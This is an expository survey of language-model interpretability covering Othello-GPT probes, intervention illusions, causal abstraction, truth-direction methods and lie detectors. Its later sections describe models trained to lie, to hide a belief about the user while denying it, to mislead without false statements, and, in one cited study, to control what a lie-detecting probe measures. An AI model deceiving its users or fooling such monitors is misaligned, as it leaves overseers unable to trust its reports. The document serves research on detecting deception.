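Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, and the moves were legal but otherwise random. The model was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from training, the rate rose only to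 0.02%, so the model could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer, but on about a quarter with the untrained network. Evidently, the trained model itself computed much of the information needed to track the board.

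To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. They held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps,

$$x' \leftarrow x - \beta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $B'$ is the board with one square changed, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from that board, and $\beta$ is the size of a step.

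Suppose a row has a black disc on A4, white discs on B4 and C4, and an empty square at D4. Black can play D4 and trap both white discs. If an edit turns C4 black, D4 no longer traps anything in that row, because the disc beside it is black. The model should then stop predicting D4, unless another line makes the move legal.

The researchers made 1,000 such edits to boards that could arise in play and another 1,000 that produced boards no legal game could reach. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's $N$ highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

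| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move the model includes displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. The model wrongly included an average of 1.3 moves per board without the edit, and one move in every 17 to 33 boards with it.

Li and colleagues did not compare these results with edits of the same size along random directions. This matters less here than it would for BERT, because a random edit might make the predictions worse but would be very unlikely to produce the correct list of legal moves for another board. The unreachable boards also make memorisation an unlikely explanation. One edit changes the legality of several moves, as expected if the stored board is the common cause that Davies requires for tacit knowledge.

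A single edit did not always last. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, probably using information the edit had left elsewhere. The researchers got the best results by repeating the change at five consecutive layers. This supports the claim that the model uses information about the board, but it does not show that the model keeps that information in any one place.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned their conclusion that the board's representation is essentially nonlinear. It found a linear representation in the same trained model by probing for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs belong to the player about to move on half the turns, so converting "mine" into "black" means combining ownership with whose turn it is. This is the same problem as the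 staircase light, and no linear probe can solve it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, which could be matched without labels with up to 99% accuracy. These findings measure what the models encode, so they extend the decoding result to other architectures, but not the evidence that a model uses what it encodes.

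### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria in 2023 for saying that a language model represents something. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information to perform a task, and that misrepresentation be possible.

The last requirement depends on the difference between information and representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a usage in which information is always true, while a representation may be false. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature.

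Othello-GPT meets the first two criteria. Its activations carry information about the board, and editing them changes its moves as predicted. After an edit, the activations indicate a black disc where the moves played would have left a white one, and the model predicts moves that suit the wrong board. This is a kind of misrepresentation, but the experimenter caused it. A better test would examine the rare illegal moves that the model predicts without interference. If a probe found a misplaced disc, and the predicted moves were legal on the mistaken board, the model's own error about the board would explain its behaviour.

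*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but not her third. Harding includes the third because, in her view, representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The objection is that neither explains anything alone. A model might represent the whole board correctly and still choose an illegal move because a later step goes wrong, so the illegal move would not be evidence of misrepresentation.

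Calling a state wrong also requires a standard. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates two possible sources, the system's task and a notion of usable format. If only linearly decodable information counts as usable, then the best linear decoder's mistakes may count as misrepresentations. By that standard, Li and colleagues' linear probes would show that Othello-GPT misrepresented about a fifth of the board, even though it almost always found a legal move. The follow-up study succeeded with different labels, which suggests that the mistakes came from the black and white labels rather than from the model. Evidence of how the model uses its state is a better guide to what the state represents than a researcher's choice of format.

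### Effects that the intervention creates

Interventions can also mislead, for example by producing a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation. In the staircase example, the next layer can compute the state of the light as $Y = X_1 + X_2 - 2X_1X_2$, using the stored product of the two switch positions. With $X_1 = 0$ and $X_2 = 1$, the product is 0 and $Y$ is 1, so the light is on. An experimenter who changes $X_1$ to 1 but leaves the stored product at 0 gets $Y = 2$, which corresponds to no state of the light. Normally the product would also have changed to 1, giving $Y = 0$. The edit shows how the next layer responds to an impossible input, which may be quite different from how it responds to normal ones. Replacing a value with one from another input doesn't remove this danger, because values that each occur normally may never occur together.

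An edit can also activate a pathway that is normally idle. Suppose the first entry of $h$ is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, but the next layer ignores it. The second entry is always 0, and the next layer would respond to it if it ever changed. A probe can read the input's type from the first entry, or from the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, since the second entry adds nothing. If an experimenter patches the value along $v$ from $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$, the result is

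$$h' = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,1).$$

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes. Changing only the first entry would have had no effect, and the second never varies unless someone interferes with it. The experimenter, seeing the output change, may wrongly conclude that the network uses $v$ to distinguish the two types of input.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the same definition. An experimenter can at least separately test the part of a direction that varies across ordinary inputs and the part that later layers respond to. In the example, neither part supports the claim that the network uses $v$.

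### Finding any algorithm in a random network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's state. If changing a variable always leads to the same answer as changing its counterpart in the network, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does.

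A simple algorithm for completing "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" stores one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second, and then outputs the other name. Here the repeated name is "Kristi", so the output is "Juana". Replacing the variable's value with the value from a sentence that repeats the first name should change the output to "Kristi".

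To make the corresponding change in the network, researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that one group of numbers stands for the variable. They apply $\phi$, replace that group with its value from the other sentence, apply $\phi^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually train $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy.

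Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if $\phi$ may be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has suitable layers and enough neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
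5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly under some map $\phi$, provided the experimenter inserts only values that inputs can produce, directly or through earlier replacements. Roughly, each activation vector identifies its input, so $\phi$ can compute from it any value the algorithm would have stored. Every output also has activations that produce it, so $\phi$ can convert the inserted values into activations that give the required answer.

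The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. The experiments test whether one can be found, including for networks that violate the last assumption because they can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the task was choosing between two names, nonlinear maps reached almost 100% accuracy on test cases not used to train the maps, even when the model's parameters were random. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors for equality, they reached over 80% with a random network. A random network has learned no algorithm for either task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

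Nonlinear maps did not always succeed in practice. For one algorithm that first copies part of the input, agreement stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were still too small. Linear maps also gave more sensible results on the name task. For the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect agreement only after full training, whereas the most complex map did so at every stage of training. But restricting the test to linear maps would miss algorithms that the network carries out with nonlinearly encoded variables. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it raises again the old question of how powerful a probe should be.

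The same objection applies only in part to the Othello-GPT experiment, which used a nonlinear probe. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. Li and colleagues trained their probe to read the board, without rewarding it for making the edits work, so the change in the model's moves was an independent test. Their probe also did poorly on a random network. Studies of alignment maps could make a similar comparison by reporting how well equally complex maps do on random networks. They could also test the maps on new names and sentence forms, as well as on more examples of the same kind.

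### Information that affects later learning

All these tests keep the parameters fixed, so they can miss information that matters only when training continues. Suppose a network's output is $\hat y = \sum_j w_j h_j$ and training reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y - y)^2$. One step of size $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,h_j.$$

If $w_j = 0$, erasing $h_j$ has no effect on the output, but it does affect the update to $w_j$. Suppose the network outputs 0, the correct answer is 1, $h_j = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The update then raises $w_j$ to 0.2, and the network starts using information it had not used before. If the experimenter has erased $h_j$, $w_j$ stays at zero.

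In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied how networks differ in their response to further training. Truong saved small transformers at various points as they learned to add numbers modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97), then continued training two copies of each saved network. One copy trained as before. For the other, Truong tripled the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, for 200 steps and then restored it. Truong measured each network's response as the difference between the two copies' errors on test questions after 500 steps.

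Truong repeated this three times for each of 114 saved networks, with different training batches each time. Differences between networks accounted for most of the variation:

$$\frac{0.1334}{0.1334 + 0.0095} \approx 0.93,$$

where 0.1334 is the variance between saved networks and 0.0095 is the variance between repetitions. The ratio fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000.

Fifteen measurements of a network's parameters, activations and gradients helped predict its response, even after Truong accounted for the overall size of its parameters and its errors on training and test questions. They explained between 9.5% and 17.5% of the remaining variation within a training run. This is evidence that a network's internal state contains information about its future learning beyond what its present error rate provides. That information may still be relevant to present outputs, since networks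 with equal error rates may give different answers, and some of the measurements describe those answers. Truong also did not change the measured properties to see whether the response changed.

The measurements were less useful for comparing networks from separate training runs. Adding them seemed to improve the matching of networks with similar responses by 16.1%, but in a control that scrambled the relevant part of the measurements between runs, 30 of 100 trials did at least as well. The result concerns one small architecture and one task, and Truong has not replicated the positive within-run finding on fresh data.

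## Whether a truth direction shows what a model believes

The experiments on BERT and Othello-GPT concerned narrow properties, such as a word's part of speech or the colour of a disc. A more ambitious aim is to find a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject, even when the model's output is wrong. Researchers call this pattern a truth direction if it lies along a straight line in the space of activation vectors, and finding one could expose an evaluation simulator.

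One way to look for a truth direction is to train a linear probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But the probe, like a reporter trained on people's labels, may learn to predict what people think is true rather than what the model believes.

### Searching without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

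For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write a contrast pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x_i^-$). They run both texts through the model and save the activations $\phi$ at the last token.

The texts differ in their final word as well as in whether they are true, and a probe could easily detect the word instead. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of each group:

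$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average for texts ending in "Yes" and $\mu^-$ the average for those ending in "No". A linear probe with weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ then assigns each text a probability $p(x)$ of being true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

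The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero. After training, the probe's estimated probability of "yes" is the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$.

Suppose activations have only two entries, with averages of $(3, 0)$ for "Yes" texts and $(-3, 0)$ for "No" texts. The question about cats gives $(3, 2)$ and $(-3, -1)$, and subtracting the averages leaves $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -1)$. With $\theta = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.88 and "No" a probability of 0.27. The consistency loss is $(0.88 - 0.73)^2 \approx 0.022$ and the confidence loss is $0.27^2 \approx 0.072$, for a total of about 0.095. Assigning 0.5 to both texts would give a total loss of 0.25. The estimated probability of "yes" is about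 0.81.

Reversing the probe, with $\theta = (0, -1)$, gives "Yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.73. Its output implies that cats are not mammals, yet its loss is only 0.037. The confidence loss favours low probabilities, but even without that bias the two probes would have the same loss, because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever end gave the higher accuracy as "true", so a CCS probe could never score below 50%.

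Averaged over five models and ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about common sense, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Prompting the same models scored 67.2%, after an adjustment to make the two answers equally common, and a linear probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of prompting when the wording of the prompt changed. The difference between CCS and prompting ranged from a gain of nearly 13 points for T5, a Google model, to a loss of about 2 points for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

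In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the prompt to induce the models to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Here the probe did recover correct answers that the model failed to give, though the evidence comes from a single model.

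### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Truth is far from the only property that satisfies the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this with a short construction. Let $h(q)$ be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

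The consistency loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence loss is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. So a probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters achieves the lowest possible loss.

This result is only about the loss. A linear probe can use only properties that can be read linearly from the activations, and few models are likely to have a direction for the number of letters. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which suitable property training finds most easily.

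Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS training finds by adding "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. They trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the probes' random starting values. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy. The words also disrupted two standard methods for finding the main groupings in data, neither of which uses logical consistency.

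Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a direction that recorded only the word would give them similar probabilities and a high consistency loss. The probes must have found a direction that depends on the word and the proposed answer together, just as a staircase light can depend on two switches. This combination has no obvious use to the model, but a probe can find it as long as it is present, whether or not the model uses it.

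A more realistic version replaced the random word with someone's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion more emphatically to get an equally clear result.

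They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the probes detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word for the proposed answer. That explanation fits less well with another experiment, in which Alice classified texts by topic and the prompt never stated her opinion of the final text. The prompt showed her classifying earlier examples correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have, but remained accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct answer.

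Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

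Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, because the labels determined which of the available properties the probes learned to detect. The results therefore do not show that information about the reviews had disappeared.

### When "not" changes the answer

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that labels don't fully solve the problem either. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B for labelled statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions. They then tested the probes on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

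| Layer of the model | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be right about 18% of the time on the negated facts, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. These probes scored between 18% and chance, so the negation affected their readings but often did not reverse them. Adding negated statements from another subject to the training data helped less than one would expect if the probes had been detecting truth.

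Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on sentences paired with their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%. The probe at the fourth layer from the end had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated sentences 0.01, although about half of each group were true.

Subtracting each group's average should have made this difficult, because a linear probe's average score, before conversion into a probability, is then the same for both groups. But the probes with these averages had a hidden layer, which could respond to other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similarly poor accuracy for the other versions they tried. Even a perfect subtraction might not be enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining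 difference need not be knowledge.

Stricter tests of consistency would eliminate some wrong properties, but others would pass. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \text{ is true and has } P) + \Pr(x \text{ is false or lacks } P) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth. The two would differ only on truths that are not commonly believed, which are among the cases where people would most want a probe's help.

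### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Researchers can test a probe more rigorously if they know in advance when a model will answer wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, with Bob in the prompt, a model would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call $12 + 25 = 47$ true. They made 96 models by training each of eight existing ones, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets.

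They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The probes could have continued to indicate the correct answer or switched to whatever the model was about to output, since these were the same throughout their training. To measure which happened, Mallen and colleagues used the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. The share of the gap recovered is

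$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his answers, but tested against the correct answers.

The best method, a labelled linear probe that received both texts of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The same method then scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). Anyone relying on such a model could therefore get much better answers from the probe than from the output.

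Probes in the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer for Bob's prompts, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. An investigator who chose a layer only by accuracy on trusted examples could easily pick one where the probe would repeat the model's mistakes.

The method of training and the wording of the prompts mattered too. For Mistral 7B, one of the models, the shares recovered on Bob's hardest questions were:

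| Probe | One wording | Mixed wordings | Mixed wordings that all end with the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Labelled, difference between the average true and false activations | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 23% | −5% | 39% |

CCS needs no labels, so it could in principle learn from questions that nobody can answer. But it did worse when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's. When it trained only on easy questions, a CCS probe that did well on Alice's prompts rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas probes trained with labels were less predictable.

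### Belief, truth or someone's answer

The quirky models show that correct answers can remain decodable when a model outputs wrong ones, but it is less clear that the model believes those correct answers. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to give the correct answer as Alice, so the true answer and the answer Alice would give are the same in every example. A probe that found Alice's answer would score the same as one that found the model's belief.

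Some of Bob's answers may also be true reports, because several datasets use prompts of the form "Does Bob think that...?" If Bob thinks a region's most populous city is its capital, "yes" may be accurate about Bob even where the city is not the capital. The model might then represent both the geographical fact and what Bob thinks, without believing anything different from what it says.

Separating these possibilities requires a question on which they differ. Suppose a country's capital is an inland city, but a model has mistaken evidence and believes it is a coastal city. A prompt introduces a traveller who thinks it is a northern city. A probe for the model's belief should indicate the coastal city, a probe for truth the inland city, and a probe for the speaker's opinion the northern city. If researchers score the probes against correct labels, the one that accurately reads the model's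 belief will look like a failure. They would need independent evidence that the model had made this mistake, for example from how it planned a route to the capital.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

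Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Probes trained on labelled data met this standard for ordinary scientific facts in LLaMA 30B, and the best probes on quirky models came fairly close to their ceiling. CCS was less reliably accurate. Researchers have to test accuracy with settled, checkable facts, so the requirement cannot rule out that the direction represents a property such as "true and easily verified online" instead of truth.

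To be coherent, a representation must behave sensibly under negation and other logical combinations, and must give the same answer when only the wording changes. A probe that classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also classify "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The LLaMA probes clearly failed under negation. CCS probes did assign a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to 1, but their accuracy was poor, so passing that test establishes little. CCS also cannot recover how confident a model is, because its loss is lower when the probabilities are more extreme. If a model were 60% sure of "yes", a probe that reported 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16, while one that reported 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of only 0.0001.

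Uniformity requires the same way of reading the representation to work across different subjects. The results are mixed. The LLaMA probes handled scientific facts after training on other subjects, and Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes could transfer between unrelated tasks. But Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false could differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity. They also regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on one subject could not read its beliefs about another.

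The requirement that the model use what a probe finds is the hardest to test. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with a man who forecasts share prices by reversing everything his uncle predicts. If the uncle is always wrong, the man's forecasts will be accurate. They depend entirely on information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe may convert information in the activations into a correct answer that the model never uses.

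Changing a model's activations along a truth direction gives better evidence of what the model believes than a probe's score does. Marks and Tegmark did this with candidate truth directions and measured the effect on a model's judgements of whether statements were true. Mallen and colleagues compared how different probes' directions affected the quirky models' outputs. The direction between the average true and false activations had a far larger effect than the one from ordinary logistic regression, although the two probes recovered nearly the same share of the gap on Bob's hard questions (69% and 68%). The probes' scores therefore did not show which direction affected the outputs more.

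A belief affects more than true-or-false judgements. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model believes that umbrellas keep people dry. If an experimenter moved the representation of that sentence towards "false", the model should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Such effects are hard to predict in general because they also depend on what the model is trying to do. A model could use a true belief about umbrellas to give good advice or to mislead.

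### Lie detectors on newer models

Recent studies mostly test whether a probe can detect when a model is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Its tests, done at the UK's AI Security Institute, provide some of the best evidence that such probes work, but they also revealed a serious failure.

One study tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. One detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, was trained only on questions about which country a city is in. After the model replied, the researchers asked whether it had just lied, and the probe read the activations at its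 yes-or-no answer. Another, the Apollo probe, was trained on true and false statements and read the activations during the reply itself. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection of 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector.

The researchers then trained models to lie without being told to in the prompt. This made it harder to tell what the models believed, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn to say it without believing it. So the researchers used models that write out their reasoning, and kept only examples where that reasoning expressed the hidden belief. One model had learned to treat its user as a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it denied having any information. The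 translation is evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because the hidden belief affects a task that does not mention it. On new tasks of this kind, models trained from one base model showed the intended belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%.

The table gives median results and includes prompted lies by the same base models for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

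| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions and has no access to activations. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on trained lies. But the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

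The Apollo probe ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four even when its balanced accuracy was close to chance. It therefore still picked up some information about lying, but the threshold for calling something a lie, chosen on ordinary chat replies, no longer worked. The change of subject also contributed to the probe's low accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep the secret about gender, the Apollo probe again did little better than chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The extra training appears to have made the lies harder for the Did-You-Lie probe to detect. The study did not examine how a change of persona affects the detectors.

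Thresholds matter for the successful results as well. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who devised the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. If an auditor used the corrected probe on 10,000 replies, 100 of them lies, and the same rates applied, it would flag about 73 lies and 99 honest replies, so most of the replies it flagged would be honest. The flags could still help an auditor decide which replies to examine, but they could not support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" with 95% confidence.

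An auditor may also detect a model's lies well without a probe. In 2025, Anthropic reported an average AUROC of 0.82 from asking models whether their own statements were truthful, including lies they had been fine-tuned to tell. Its best method, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. The tests differed from those of Cooney and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they set a high baseline for probes.

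Mallen and colleagues argue convincingly that a probe can still be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or a human reviewer, provided it makes different mistakes. An auditor can then investigate the cases where they disagree. This benefit would disappear if a model learned to control what the probe measures, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model to do so. It recommends combining its method of reading withheld knowledge with other checks.

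Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three openly available models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car has been in an accident might reply that it passed its inspection last week. The reply may be true and the seller may believe it, so a probe that correctly marked it as true would not warn the buyer that it was misleading.

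## Having a language model describe internal states

A truth probe is limited to the question it was trained on, while a verbalizer can take any question about another model's activations and reply in words. But a verbalizer also brings its own knowledge. Unlike a linear probe, which starts with no facts about France, it may contain as much information about France as the model it is reading.

### From a borrowed prompt to a trained reader

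Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced one of the earliest methods, Patchscopes, in 2024. Suppose an experimenter gives the model under study the text "the Eiffel Tower" and saves its activation vector at the last word from layer 15. The experimenter then gives a second copy of the model a prompt such as "X is in the city of", replaces the activation at X with the saved vector, and lets the copy continue. If it continues with "Paris", the vector carried enough information to identify the tower. This requires no training when the two models are identical, because they represent information in the same way. If they differ, the experimenter first has to train a conversion between their activations.

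Later that year, Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as artificial conversations in which instructions give an assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from part of a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to give the known answer.

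Karvonen and colleagues call their own verbalizers Activation Oracles. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after a stretch of text. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector $v$. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation $h$ at that placeholder becomes

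$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 200)$, the formula adds $(0, 5)$ to $h$ and gives $(3, 9)$. This rescaling lets the oracle read vectors from any layer, but it discards the length of $v$ and any information it carried.

A successor from 2026 does without question-and-answer pairs. In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, a verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

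$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Nothing in this formula requires readable English. The researchers therefore started both models on summaries of ordinary text, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished pairs left 20–40% of the squared error that would result from always guessing the average activation.

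### The same score without the activations

A verbalizer may answer well without conveying privileged information, which only the target's internal states can give. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a test from earlier studies. The target reads a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer answers a question about that subject, such as what the country's currency is. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

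| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes because the researchers inserted the saved vector at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer. When they inserted a vector from layer 15 at only one layer, Llama's average was about 0.10.

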